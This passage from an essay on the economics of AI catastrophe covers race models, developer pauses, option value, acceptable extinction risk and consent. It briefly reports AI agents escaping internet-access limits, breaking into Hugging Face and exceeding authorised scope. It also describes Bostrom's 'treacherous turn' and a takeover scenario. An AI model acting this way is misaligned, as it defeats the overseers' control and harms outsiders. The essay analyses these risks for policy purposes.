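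The next table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set to 1, which means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as rising from the lowest capability to the highest. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. The lower value of e, two-sevenths, fits the staff in the running example. If a rival succeeds, they lose the $20bn profit but keep lives worth $50bn to them, so the rival's success is worth five-sevenths as much to them as their own.

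| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 2/7 | 5 teams, e = 2/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 30% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 48% | 61% |
| Every team knows them all | 67% | 83% | 26% | 49% |

Shared fate makes a large difference here. The risk is lower in every row when the teams mainly fear for their lives, and two ignorant teams take no risk at all. But adding rivals raises the danger in every case shown. (If μ is large and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce it, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is then less likely to win.)

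Developers' knowledge of how they compare with their rivals also raises the danger. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and when two teams know they are close, each can see that a small cut in safety might win the race. This would favor secrecy if developers chose their precautions only once.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, using a model in which two companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily as research on controlling AI improves, and the danger begins when the leading company gets ahead of it. Both companies care only about their profits, which a disaster would end. If the danger is great enough, the only stable outcome within the main class of strategies studied is pacing, where the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate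 levels of danger, both pacing and racing are stable, and at low levels, only racing is. Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that breaks away can build a lead before its rival responds.

The second model is probably the better guide to the effects of information because real developers release several models a year and can react to each other, though it includes only two companies. It supports Amodei's view that developers should admit outside evaluators. It also shows that shared fate helps least when the danger to the companies is small. They restrain each other when that danger is large, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster may not stop them racing, even if it would be far too high for everyone else.

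Gan (2026) gives illustrative numbers for the effect of more rivals in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper, developers choose how fast to move through the dangerous period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms human experts at everything.

| | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all developers | 69 months | 6% |
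| Two racing developers | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule is the one best for the developers themselves, since Gan leaves out everybody else's losses. Under this rule, the developers accept another month's delay if it lowers the accumulated hazard (roughly, the chance of catastrophe when the chance is small) by 0.25 percentage points. One of three racing developers would require a reduction of 8.3 points for the same delay. Of that, 0.25 points is because it is impatient for its profit, another 0.5 is because it counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and 7.5 is because a delay helps its rivals win. Developers who feared only for themselves would therefore choose to go slowly if they could bind each other. A developer that slows down alone achieves much less, because the others slow only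 part of the way.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that three developers would go that fast. The calculation therefore shows how strong competition has to be before people would take such a risk with their own companies, but it can't show that developers are racing.

A little experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people playing a simple race tended to choose unsafe options when they were behind. The researchers found this pattern by exploring the data, not by testing a preregistered prediction. The players also risked only their own payoffs. Because they always had a rival, the experiment doesn't measure how much rivalry adds to unsafe choices.

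### What developers have done

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. In Currie's model, too, a developer can maintain the level of safety that society would choose only if it is far enough ahead. A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, and Anthropic withdrew it for that case. It may sincerely believe that pausing would achieve little if its rivals didn't pause too, as most of the race models imply.

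Events in the summer and autumn provided evidence on the other side. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in August, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI went further in September, pausing all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models after an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. A few days later, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

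No law required any of this, and neither company waited for its rivals to do the same, which the simplest race models don't predict. These steps may also have been expensive. If a model that earns $20bn stays competitive for about six months, as Cochrane supposed, losing two weeks costs $1.5bn. Losing six weeks, as long as Anthropic delayed its next model, costs about $4.6bn, nearly as much as the precaution in the running example.

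But most of these pauses followed failures that the companies had already seen in their own systems. OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to stop, since few customers want an agent that ignores its instructions, and it faced lawsuits and angry senators. In early July, when the warnings were only internal, it had resumed testing within two days. Its later conduct is good evidence that developers react to visible dangers that threaten their business, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe may come without a visible warning. A pause of a few weeks is also much shorter than the extra four years that Gan's developers would choose if they could act together.

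### Benefits that developers don't keep

Barnett said the case for a tax holds only if AI's benefits to outsiders don't outweigh its harms to them. Those benefits could be large. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in "Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy" (2004) that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, while most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. The developer in the running example keeps $20bn out of $50bn, or 40%, which is a much larger share than Nordhaus estimated.

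If the expected harm with the precaution were $25bn instead of $10bn, society would still gain $20bn from the project, which is the $50bn of earnings and benefits minus $5bn for the precaution and $25bn of harm. But a developer earning $20bn would lose $10bn after paying for the precaution and a $25bn tax, so it would cancel the project. If developers kept only 2% of the value, a project earning $20bn would bring others $980bn, and cancelling it because of the same tax would cost society $970bn.

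The developer still should not be free to do as it likes. If the precaution removes nine-tenths of the danger, the expected harm without it is $250bn. An untaxed developer would skip it, and society would lose $200bn. Others gain $30bn whether or not the developer takes the precaution, so that benefit is a reason to let the project go ahead but not to skip the precaution.

One solution is to keep the tax and also pay the developer $30bn for the benefits it brings to others. The developer would then gain $20bn with the precaution and lose $200bn without it. But officials would have to estimate those benefits, and Hayek gave good reasons to think they can't. Requiring the precaution without the tax would work as well in this case, because the developer would earn $15bn and go ahead, and society would get its $20bn. Uncaptured benefits therefore weaken the argument for a full tax much more than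 the argument for a rule about containment or testing.

Nordhaus's estimate is also an average for the American economy from 1948 to 2001, and we can learn little from it about the profit from being first. A developer that beats its rival by a month may win the whole $20bn, while the public gets the benefits only a month sooner. Developers could therefore have too much reason to hurry even if they keep far too little of what AI is worth.

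## Whether mistakes can be corrected afterwards

Developers in a hurry make mistakes. Defenders of free markets reply that people learn from mistakes, and that a society that allows mistakes often ends up safer than one that tries to prevent them all. They are right about most technologies, but people have to survive a mistake to learn from it.

### Learning from accidents

In 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months. The manufacturer and the British authorities had thought the cabin strong enough. Government investigators put a Comet in a tank of water, raised and lowered its cabin pressure to imitate thousands of flights, and found that metal fatigue had split the cabin open. Builders of later jets used these findings. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that a passenger's chance of being killed fell from 1 in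 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky built a general argument on cases like this in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and learn from them. He said that forbidding people to try anything until they have shown it is safe amounts to "trial without error".

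Thierer defends permissionless innovation mostly because requiring permission prevents inventions. Wildavsky thought it also makes people less safe. People can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur, so a society that guards against all of them spends most of its effort on the wrong ones. Many things also both cause harm and prevent it, like a vaccine that harms a few people and saves many more. Wealth and general knowledge help against whatever goes wrong, including things nobody predicted.

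This argument assumes that someone survives to learn from the mistake. The Comets' passengers died, but airlines could ground the remaining aircraft and engineers could redesign them. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued that trial and error works only under special conditions, which nuclear power doesn't meet. Wildavsky replied that trial and error means risking small dangers to avoid or reduce large ones. He also accepted acting in advance when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it.

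The breach of Hugging Face was arguably one of these small dangers, and OpenAI did change its behaviour afterwards. But people can learn about large dangers from small ones only if the two are alike. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while people can still switch it off and behaves badly once they can't. Nobody knows how likely this is, and people couldn't find out from a record of successful small trials, because such a system would pass them all.

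### The value of waiting

In "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how irreversibility changes a cost-benefit calculation. Their example was the development of wild land, which people can postpone but can't undo.

Suppose a project pays 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. There is a 1 in 5 chance that it is dangerous, in which case it pays nothing and causes 100 in permanent harm.

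| Choice | Result if safe | Result if dangerous | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build now | 20 | −100 | −4 |
| Wait one period, find out, and build only if safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Build now, if the harm can be stopped at 10 | 20 | −10 | 14 |

If people had to decide once and for all, their best choice would be never to build, which is worth 0. Being able to wait and find out is worth 8, which economists call an option value.

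Waiting can be best even when building now would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the chance of danger is 1 in 10, building now is worth 8, but waiting is worth 9. Arrow and Fisher's main point was that a planner who ignores the chance to learn will do too many irreversible things, and this holds even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. (With these payoffs, waiting stops being worthwhile when the chance falls below 1 in 11.)

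When the harm can be stopped at 10, waiting is worse than building now by 6, so Wildavsky doesn't really contradict Arrow and Fisher. Most inventions that free-market writers cite were also ones whose harm could be stopped.

Waiting is also useless if nobody learns anything during the wait. Afterwards, the odds are the same and only one payment of 10 is left, so people still shouldn't build. Partial knowledge can be enough, though. Suppose an inspection during the wait passes every safe project but misses some dangerous ones. If the chance of danger is 1 in 5, waiting is worthwhile as long as the inspection catches more than six in ten dangerous projects.

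### Where the knowledge comes from

Acemoglu and Lensman apply this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some industries that have switched by then can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so the best policy first allows the switch in industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then gradually allows it in the others.

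In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear, so the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and about 3% after 40. If it happens, half the industries using the new technology cannot stop using it, and the damage is between one and five times their output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, society should take about 40 years to adopt it fully, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

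People may have two reasons to adopt a better technology more slowly. A more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it. And when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, a few years' delay loses little compared with permanent damage. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year. At that rate, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 71 times the first year's damage, but at 3.8% growth it is 500 times. Their 60-year result is therefore sensitive to the growth rate, and would be much less dramatic if that rate were further below the discount rate. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement is a reason to adopt the technology faster.

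Companies in the model switch to the new technology too early, because they count only the damage that falls on them. A separate tax for each industry would correct this, but officials would need to know a lot about each one. A cruder rule that bans the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date can still do better than leaving companies alone.

In this model, society learns equally fast whether every industry uses the technology or none does. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and thinks it explains why the model favours delay. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harm only through use, and that wider use makes them more likely to discover it in time.

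Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods but, if it is harmful, also does 30 of damage in each. If people cannot learn whether it is harmful, it is worth using when the chance of harm is below 1 in 3. If full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and people can then stop, it is worth using when the chance is below 1 in 2. Between those two thresholds, people accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether they can gain in the second.

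If people can't reduce their use later, learning has a more complicated effect in Gans's model. The table keeps the same benefits and damage.

| Chance of harm | Best use in the first period if nobody can learn | Best use in the first period if people learn by using it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | full | 58% of full use |
| 35% | none | 46% of full use |

An optimist should slow down and see what happens, while a mild pessimist should start in order to find out.

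The two papers disagree more about how people discover harm than about economics. Acemoglu and Lensman say that early use in a few industries might help people learn, but they leave this for later research. Gans is mostly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he is probably right that people discover some harms of this sort through use. Laboratory tests cannot show how a generation of students will respond to AI that writes essays. But they can show whether a model can break out of a sealed computing environment, and people would much rather learn that before customers start using the model.

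However, a trial can itself cause the damage. In March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. Nielsen (2026) reports in *Which Future?* that its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and that the fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the blast, and they discovered their error from the accident.

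Suppose that in the two-period project with a 1 in 5 chance of danger, people can learn only by building, but can start at a tenth of the full size. If the trial would also do only a tenth of the harm, running it and then building in full if all goes well is worth 6.8. If even a small trial can do the full 100 of harm, the same plan is worth −11.2. Whether it is cautious or reckless to experiment with an AI system capable of a catastrophe therefore depends on how well the test is contained. OpenAI's test in July was meant to be contained and still harmed outsiders.

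### Harms without a limit

Martin Weitzman, who compared taxes with limits in 1974, argued in "On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change" (2009) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail completely. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

Weitzman's argument needs two assumptions. The first is that losses hurt more the less people have left, without limit. For instance, each halving of income might hurt twice as much as the one before. The second is that the probability of extreme losses falls slowly as they get worse, which statisticians call a fat tail. In the income example, if each further halving is at least half as likely as the one before, the expected harm is infinite, and society should give up almost everything it has to avoid the risk. Weitzman thought fat tails arise naturally when people have little past data, because they don't know how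 wide the range of possible outcomes is. He was writing about the climate but listed runaway computer systems among the other risks the argument might apply to.

William Nordhaus replied in "The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change" (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The answer is finite if the tail is a little thinner or there is a limit to how bad things can get. He also objected that a society that accepted the theorem would spend nearly all its income to avoid the smallest chance of extinction, and that no society does this.

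The value of a statistical life supports Nordhaus here, because it puts a finite price on a risk of death. At $10m each, the deaths of all 8 billion people come to $80,000tn, so avoiding a 1 in 1 billion chance of extinction would be worth $80m. That leaves out future generations, but $80m is far less than everything we have. Weitzman agreed that some limit must exist, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where one sets it and on the probability of events that nobody has ever seen.

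If any chance of an infinite loss justified stopping AI, any chance that AI would prevent one would also justify hurrying. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI point out that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so they are not convinced that its possible harms are "more infinite" than its benefits. Weitzman's argument is a good reason to distrust a precise-looking figure like the $100bn of expected harm in the running example, but it doesn't settle whether to build AI.

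### What delay costs

Delaying an AI model can also cause deaths. In the running example, the precaution prevents 9,000 expected deaths. Suppose it delayed the model by a year instead of costing $5bn. If the model would have saved more than 9,000 lives in that year, perhaps by helping to develop drugs, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented. If the danger were a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, the precaution would prevent 7.2 million expected deaths. The model would then have to save more than about 12% of the people who die in a year for the delay to cause more deaths than it prevented.

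In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction society should accept for the sake of growth. In the paper's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. A year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption to an average American, so a 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gained, so it makes sense to start using AI. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive is worth more, so they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If the risk were 2% a year, it would be equivalent to losing 12% of consumption from the outset, and they shouldn't start.

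How soon society should stop running the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people, which economists measure by a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If the coefficient is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people consume 57% more and the total risk of extinction is 4%.

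In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting at Jones's baseline discount rate.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

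When risk aversion is 2 or more, there is a limit to how well off money can make anyone, so even infinite consumption is worth little risk. This limit doesn't apply to longer life, because people would be accepting one chance of death to reduce another. At a risk aversion of 2, the highest risk worth taking is 4.9% if AI offers only wealth and 29% if it also doubles the length of life. Someone with that risk aversion who believed the AI Impacts survey's median answer of 10% should therefore refuse the gamble in the first case and accept it in the second.

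Giving more weight to the future widens the gap between these figures. With infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but rises from 30% to 91% if they double. The 91% figure is so high partly because the population grows faster forever when people die later. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones finds that a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50% to double lifespans.

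Jones treats everyone's extinction as no worse than each person separately facing the same chance of death, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. He also compares using AI with never using it, though he says waiting might be better if safety research could lower the risk. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. A coding error distorted the original results. With the corrected code from August 2025, a pause is best in some cases.

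Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can do all human work and then takes over the important decisions. They treat the takeover as irreversible because the machines' abilities would grow much faster than ours. They find that society should spend heavily on safety even if extinction is unlikely, and should often prefer not to develop such AI if the danger can't be eliminated. The second finding fails only if well-being has no ceiling, and even then the safety spending is worthwhile. Jones's cautious results also depend on a ceiling, so the two papers are not independent evidence for caution.

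In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest case against long delays in developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette as others often do, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and so give them about 1,400 more years of life. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

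That figure compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should launch now. It also counts a year in the distant future as equal to next year. If we discount future years by 3%, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the 97% falls to about 44%.

Bostrom's models of timing are more useful. He assumes that a person has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying during a year of delay. Delay is then worthwhile, roughly, as long as each year of safety research raises the chance of avoiding disaster by more than 2.5% of its current value. If the risk of disaster starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should wait about nine years, until the risk is down to about 20%. If the risk starts at 10%, they shouldn't wait at all. Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is less than ten years, though discounting and risk aversion tend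 to lengthen it.

He also expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so he often favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it. This plan assumes that they can study a finished superintelligence without letting it out.

The biggest limitation is that Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive. On this view, extinction is very bad because 8 billion people die, but not because it prevents future generations from existing. In a 2003 paper that did count future people, he showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. His online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that the new paper omits important factors. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which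 he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. But anyone who wants a delay of decades still owes an answer to people who are old or ill now, because their deaths during the delay would be just as irreversible.

### Whether rules can be reversed

If regulation is hard to undo, Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also applies to regulators. In 1973, the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so it also banned quiet supersonic flights. President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025.

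Other rules disappear quickly. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. Winter and Bullock describe how a proposed rule that would have made developers report on their most advanced models was abandoned afterwards. Laws are harder to undo than executive orders, but developers can use their money and lawyers to try to get rules repealed.

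In the two-period project, when the chance of danger is 1 in 10, waiting is worth 9 and building now is worth 8, assuming officials will permit the project once they know it is safe. If there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that they won't, building now is better. When the chance of danger is 1 in 5, building now is worth less than nothing, so even a permanent ban would be better. The possibility that rules will become permanent is therefore a strong objection to regulating moderate risks, but a weak one when the risks are severe.

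A later government can also repeal a bad rule, though it can't bring back people who died waiting for a treatment the rule delayed. No government would remain to correct a mistake that caused human extinction.

Winter and Bullock want to avoid locking in either mistake. They propose that governments hold off on heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on being ready to regulate well, an approach they call radical optionality. Governments would require developers to report to officials and publish their safety policies. They would also protect employees who reveal dangers and pay for much more testing. Independent auditors would come later. The burden could be very light, since by Winter and Bullock's account the abandoned reporting rule would have made about five companies send one email every few months.

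There are good reasons for holding back detailed rules. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100m to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6m on the final training run of the base model behind a leading system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the criteria for which models a law covers. They also favour "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified event happens.

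Preparation alone wouldn't make the developer in the running example buy its $5bn precaution. An auditor might notice that the precaution was missing, but somebody would still need the power to require it. Winter and Bullock warn that building a capable regulator takes years, so governments can't wait until the danger is unmistakable. An if-then rule may also come too late if it is triggered by a serious accident. It would work better if it required developers to contain a model properly once a test showed, for example, that the model could break into well-defended computers.

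Their essay appeared in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They accept that substantive rules could become necessary if grave risks to public safety emerged. A recoverable break-in seems enough to justify a containment rule, though hardly a halt to AI development.

Lawmakers could add an expiry date, so that the rule would lapse unless they renewed it. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a rule will end, though. Congress wrote the Price-Anderson Act's limit on nuclear liability to last ten years, and the limit is still in force.

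## Whether a risk to everyone needs everyone's consent

Bostrom and Jones calculate how much risk people should accept for the sake of longer and richer lives. Even if their calculations are right, a few companies are now taking that risk for everybody, and nobody has asked most of the people who could die. Pigouvians and libertarians can agree on the size of the harm and still disagree about whether the lack of consent matters.

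### The compensation test

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed the compensation test in 1939. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper but reduced landlords' incomes. The government could have taxed the people who gained, paid the landlords for their whole loss, and still left the gainers better off. Kaldor thought this was enough to justify repeal on economic grounds. He said that whether the landlords should actually receive the money was a political question that economists had no special authority to answer.

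The project in the running example passes the test as long as the developer takes the $5bn precaution. A Pigouvian tax ensures that the developer does so, no matter who receives the revenue. Suppose the US Treasury collects the $10bn and spends it at home. People in other countries, who make up 96% of the world's population, then bear $9.6bn of the expected harm and get none of the revenue. A follower of Pigou may think this unfair but would still call the outcome efficient.

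Economists have an argument against compensating victims, but it doesn't apply to a catastrophe from AI. If a factory compensates whoever lives next door, more people will move nearby, and its smoke will do more damage. Nobody can move into or out of reach of a worldwide risk, so compensation wouldn't increase the damage in this way.

Hicks argued in 1941 that if a society keeps applying the test, nearly everyone will probably be better off in the long run, because the people who lose from one project gain from others. This is plausible for roads and tariffs. It is less plausible when the losers die, because they can't gain from later projects, and human extinction would mean there were no later projects at all.

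A person who starts from rights wants the people put at risk to give permission, or at least to be paid. With the precaution, the project brings outsiders an average of $3.75 each in benefits and $1.25 in expected harm. If half the world's people get none of the benefits, each of those 4 billion people is $1.25 worse off, and paying them all would take $5bn of the $15bn the developer has left. A Pigouvian is satisfied if the developer could pay them, but a libertarian wants it to actually pay, and many would add that people must be free to refuse the money.

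Consent may also affect how large the harm is. In a rough estimate from 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr found that people accept risks about 1,000 times as large from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. The usual $10m value of a statistical life comes largely from risks that people chose to take in their jobs and purchases. If they would want more than 4.5 times that amount to accept an imposed risk, the project would fail the compensation test even with the precaution.

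### Forms of consent

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell came closest to requiring everyone's express consent. In 1896, he proposed that a parliament vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and approve the package only if the vote was unanimous or nearly so. He reasoned that if the spending is worth more than it costs, there must be a way to divide the taxes that leaves everybody better off. A unanimous vote would show that someone had found such a division, so no official would have to estimate the gains and losses.

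Unanimity is practically impossible among 8 billion people. If one person in a million refused, that would be 8,000 people. For an even chance that everyone agrees, each person's chance of refusing would have to be less than about 1 in 11 billion. Some of the people refusing would be holding out for more money, but others would sincerely object. Wicksell was willing to accept approximate unanimity so that a small minority couldn't block everything. That would make a decision possible, but it would impose the risk on the 8,000 people who refused.

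John Locke wrote in 1689 that anyone who even travels freely on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language isn't free to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who could get off only by jumping into the sea. Hume's objection applies even more strongly to a worldwide risk, because nobody can move away from it.

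Someone who gives up chatbots is in just as much danger as before, so using AI isn't consent to the risk, though developers might argue that it is. People can also use AI while thinking it is bad for society. In an October 2026 Ipsos poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% of Americans said AI is bad for society and 50% said it is good for them personally, so at least 7% said both.

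Other philosophers and economists ask what people *would* agree to. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone who didn't know which member of society they would turn out to be would choose whatever gives the best average result. In the running example, this person would reject the project without the precaution, because the average outsider would lose $8.75, and accept it with the precaution, because the average outsider would gain $2.50. But this test is the same as cost-benefit analysis. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". A surgeon may guess what an unconscious patient would want because the patient can't answer, but most of the public can be asked.

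### How large a majority

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock looked for a voting rule less demanding than unanimity. They imagined people choosing the rule before they know which decisions will come up. If only a few people have to agree, others will often impose decisions you dislike, but if nearly everyone has to agree, reaching a decision takes a lot of time and bargaining. The best rule minimizes the combined cost of unwanted decisions and of reaching agreement. The table uses invented figures, in dollars per person, for ordinary decisions and for dangerous ones where losing a vote costs ten times as much.

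| Share who must agree | Cost of reaching agreement | Loss when others outvote you, ordinary decisions | Total | Loss when others outvote you, dangerous decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10 | 30 | 40 | 300 | 310 |
| 75% | 30 | 15 | 45 | 150 | 180 |
| 90% | 80 | 6 | 86 | 60 | 140 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A simple majority is best for ordinary decisions and a 90% majority for dangerous ones. Buchanan and Tullock thought people could agree unanimously on a constitution that lets smaller majorities settle most matters, but that they would insist on near-unanimity before a government could change basic rights.

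This does not necessarily mean that restricting AI should also take a very large majority, because Buchanan and Tullock counted the costs that private people impose on each other when there is no law, as well as those that voters impose. Without a law, a company's directors decide whether to take the risk, and they need the agreement of far fewer than 51% of the people exposed to it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which draws on Starr's work, makes a similar complaint that technologists, rather than democratic deliberation, are setting the tolerances for AI risk.

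An American law would be a modest improvement on this. Americans at least share a constitution that sets out how they make laws, but people in Bangladesh never agreed to a rule that lets the US Congress decide what risks they run.

### Apocalypse insurance

If people can't all vote on the risk, developers could perhaps buy permission to impose it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed this in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023).

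Soares starts from limited liability, which he calls a subsidy to risk. For ordinary accidents, he would rely on liability insurance. People who take risks they can't cover with money or insurance keep any gains and leave the losses to their neighbours. Soares calls this "theft with extra steps" and thinks a free market depends on preventing it as much as on preventing ordinary theft.

Ordinary insurance doesn't work for the end of the world, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim and so would sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares therefore wants developers to pay every person they put at risk before they are allowed to take the risk. A strict libertarian, he says, might also bill airlines a very small amount for the chance that a plane falls on his house. The amount a developer owes would depend on its behaviour, so recklessness would become unaffordable.

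Soares suggests large prediction markets as one way for society to notice the risk. Developers could pay for the risk they impose partly with a share of the wealth they expect to create. Ideally, no state would enforce any of this, and people would refuse to trade with anyone who didn't cover the risks they impose. Soares doesn't expect this to happen. He supports a worldwide shutdown of AI development, enforced by states, as a last resort, because states are the means of coordination we have.

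In the running example, the developer would have $5bn left after paying everyone $1.25, but a cost of 63 cents per transfer would use that up. If the danger were extinction, the developer could afford to pay everyone only if the chance of extinction after the precaution were below about 1 in 5.3 million.

Soares doesn't settle whether people may turn the money down. If they may, the 8,000 who refuse can stop the project. Otherwise, apocalypse insurance is a tax whose proceeds the government shares out equally. That is fairer than letting the US Treasury keep the money, and it answers much of the charge of theft, but people still haven't consented, just as you haven't sold your painting to a man who takes it and leaves you its market price. Nozick made a related complaint that compulsory compensation gives people only the least they would have accepted.

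### Objections to the proposal

Commenters on the post raised several difficulties, including the lack of an agreed probability on which to base a premium. One commenter estimated a premium anyway. He took the 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 that a group of successful forecasters had given, multiplied it by the value of the world, which he put at 20 times its annual economic output, and divided the result into 77 yearly payments. This came to about $100bn a year for the whole industry.

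The reader called this a vast underestimate because it puts no value on human life. If each of the world's 8 billion lives is worth $10m, the same calculation gives about $3.9tn a year. Using the 10% chance from the AI Impacts survey raises that to about $104tn, roughly the world's annual output. He also noticed that under his own method, anyone with more than a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1m a year. It is hard to call the premium a market price when it can vary by a factor of 1,000 depending on whose estimate one uses.

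The same reader thought the plan would be almost worthless if developers could pay in future wealth. Suppose OpenAI planned to keep 10% of the universe and give humanity 90%. It could raise humanity's share to 91% and claim to have paid for the risk without changing anything it does today. If developers couldn't pay in future wealth, the premium might effectively ban a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a utopia.

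Soares had anticipated part of this. He doubted that developers had the right to give away the future, and he pointed out that a developer should be able to offer only the value of having the benefits sooner if a safer company would bring the same ones slightly later. In his reply, he agreed that the proposal was incomplete and said he was making the theoretical point that risking other people's lives without being able to pay is an indirect form of theft.

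For some people, no payment would be enough. One reader said he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1m, but not for any sum if he already had $50m. A developer would have to satisfy everyone, so a single rich person could make the risk impossible to insure. Another reader replied that money was the wrong thing to offer, and asked what chance of living 1,000 healthy years would be worth a 16% risk of death. That offer would persuade more people, but not everyone.

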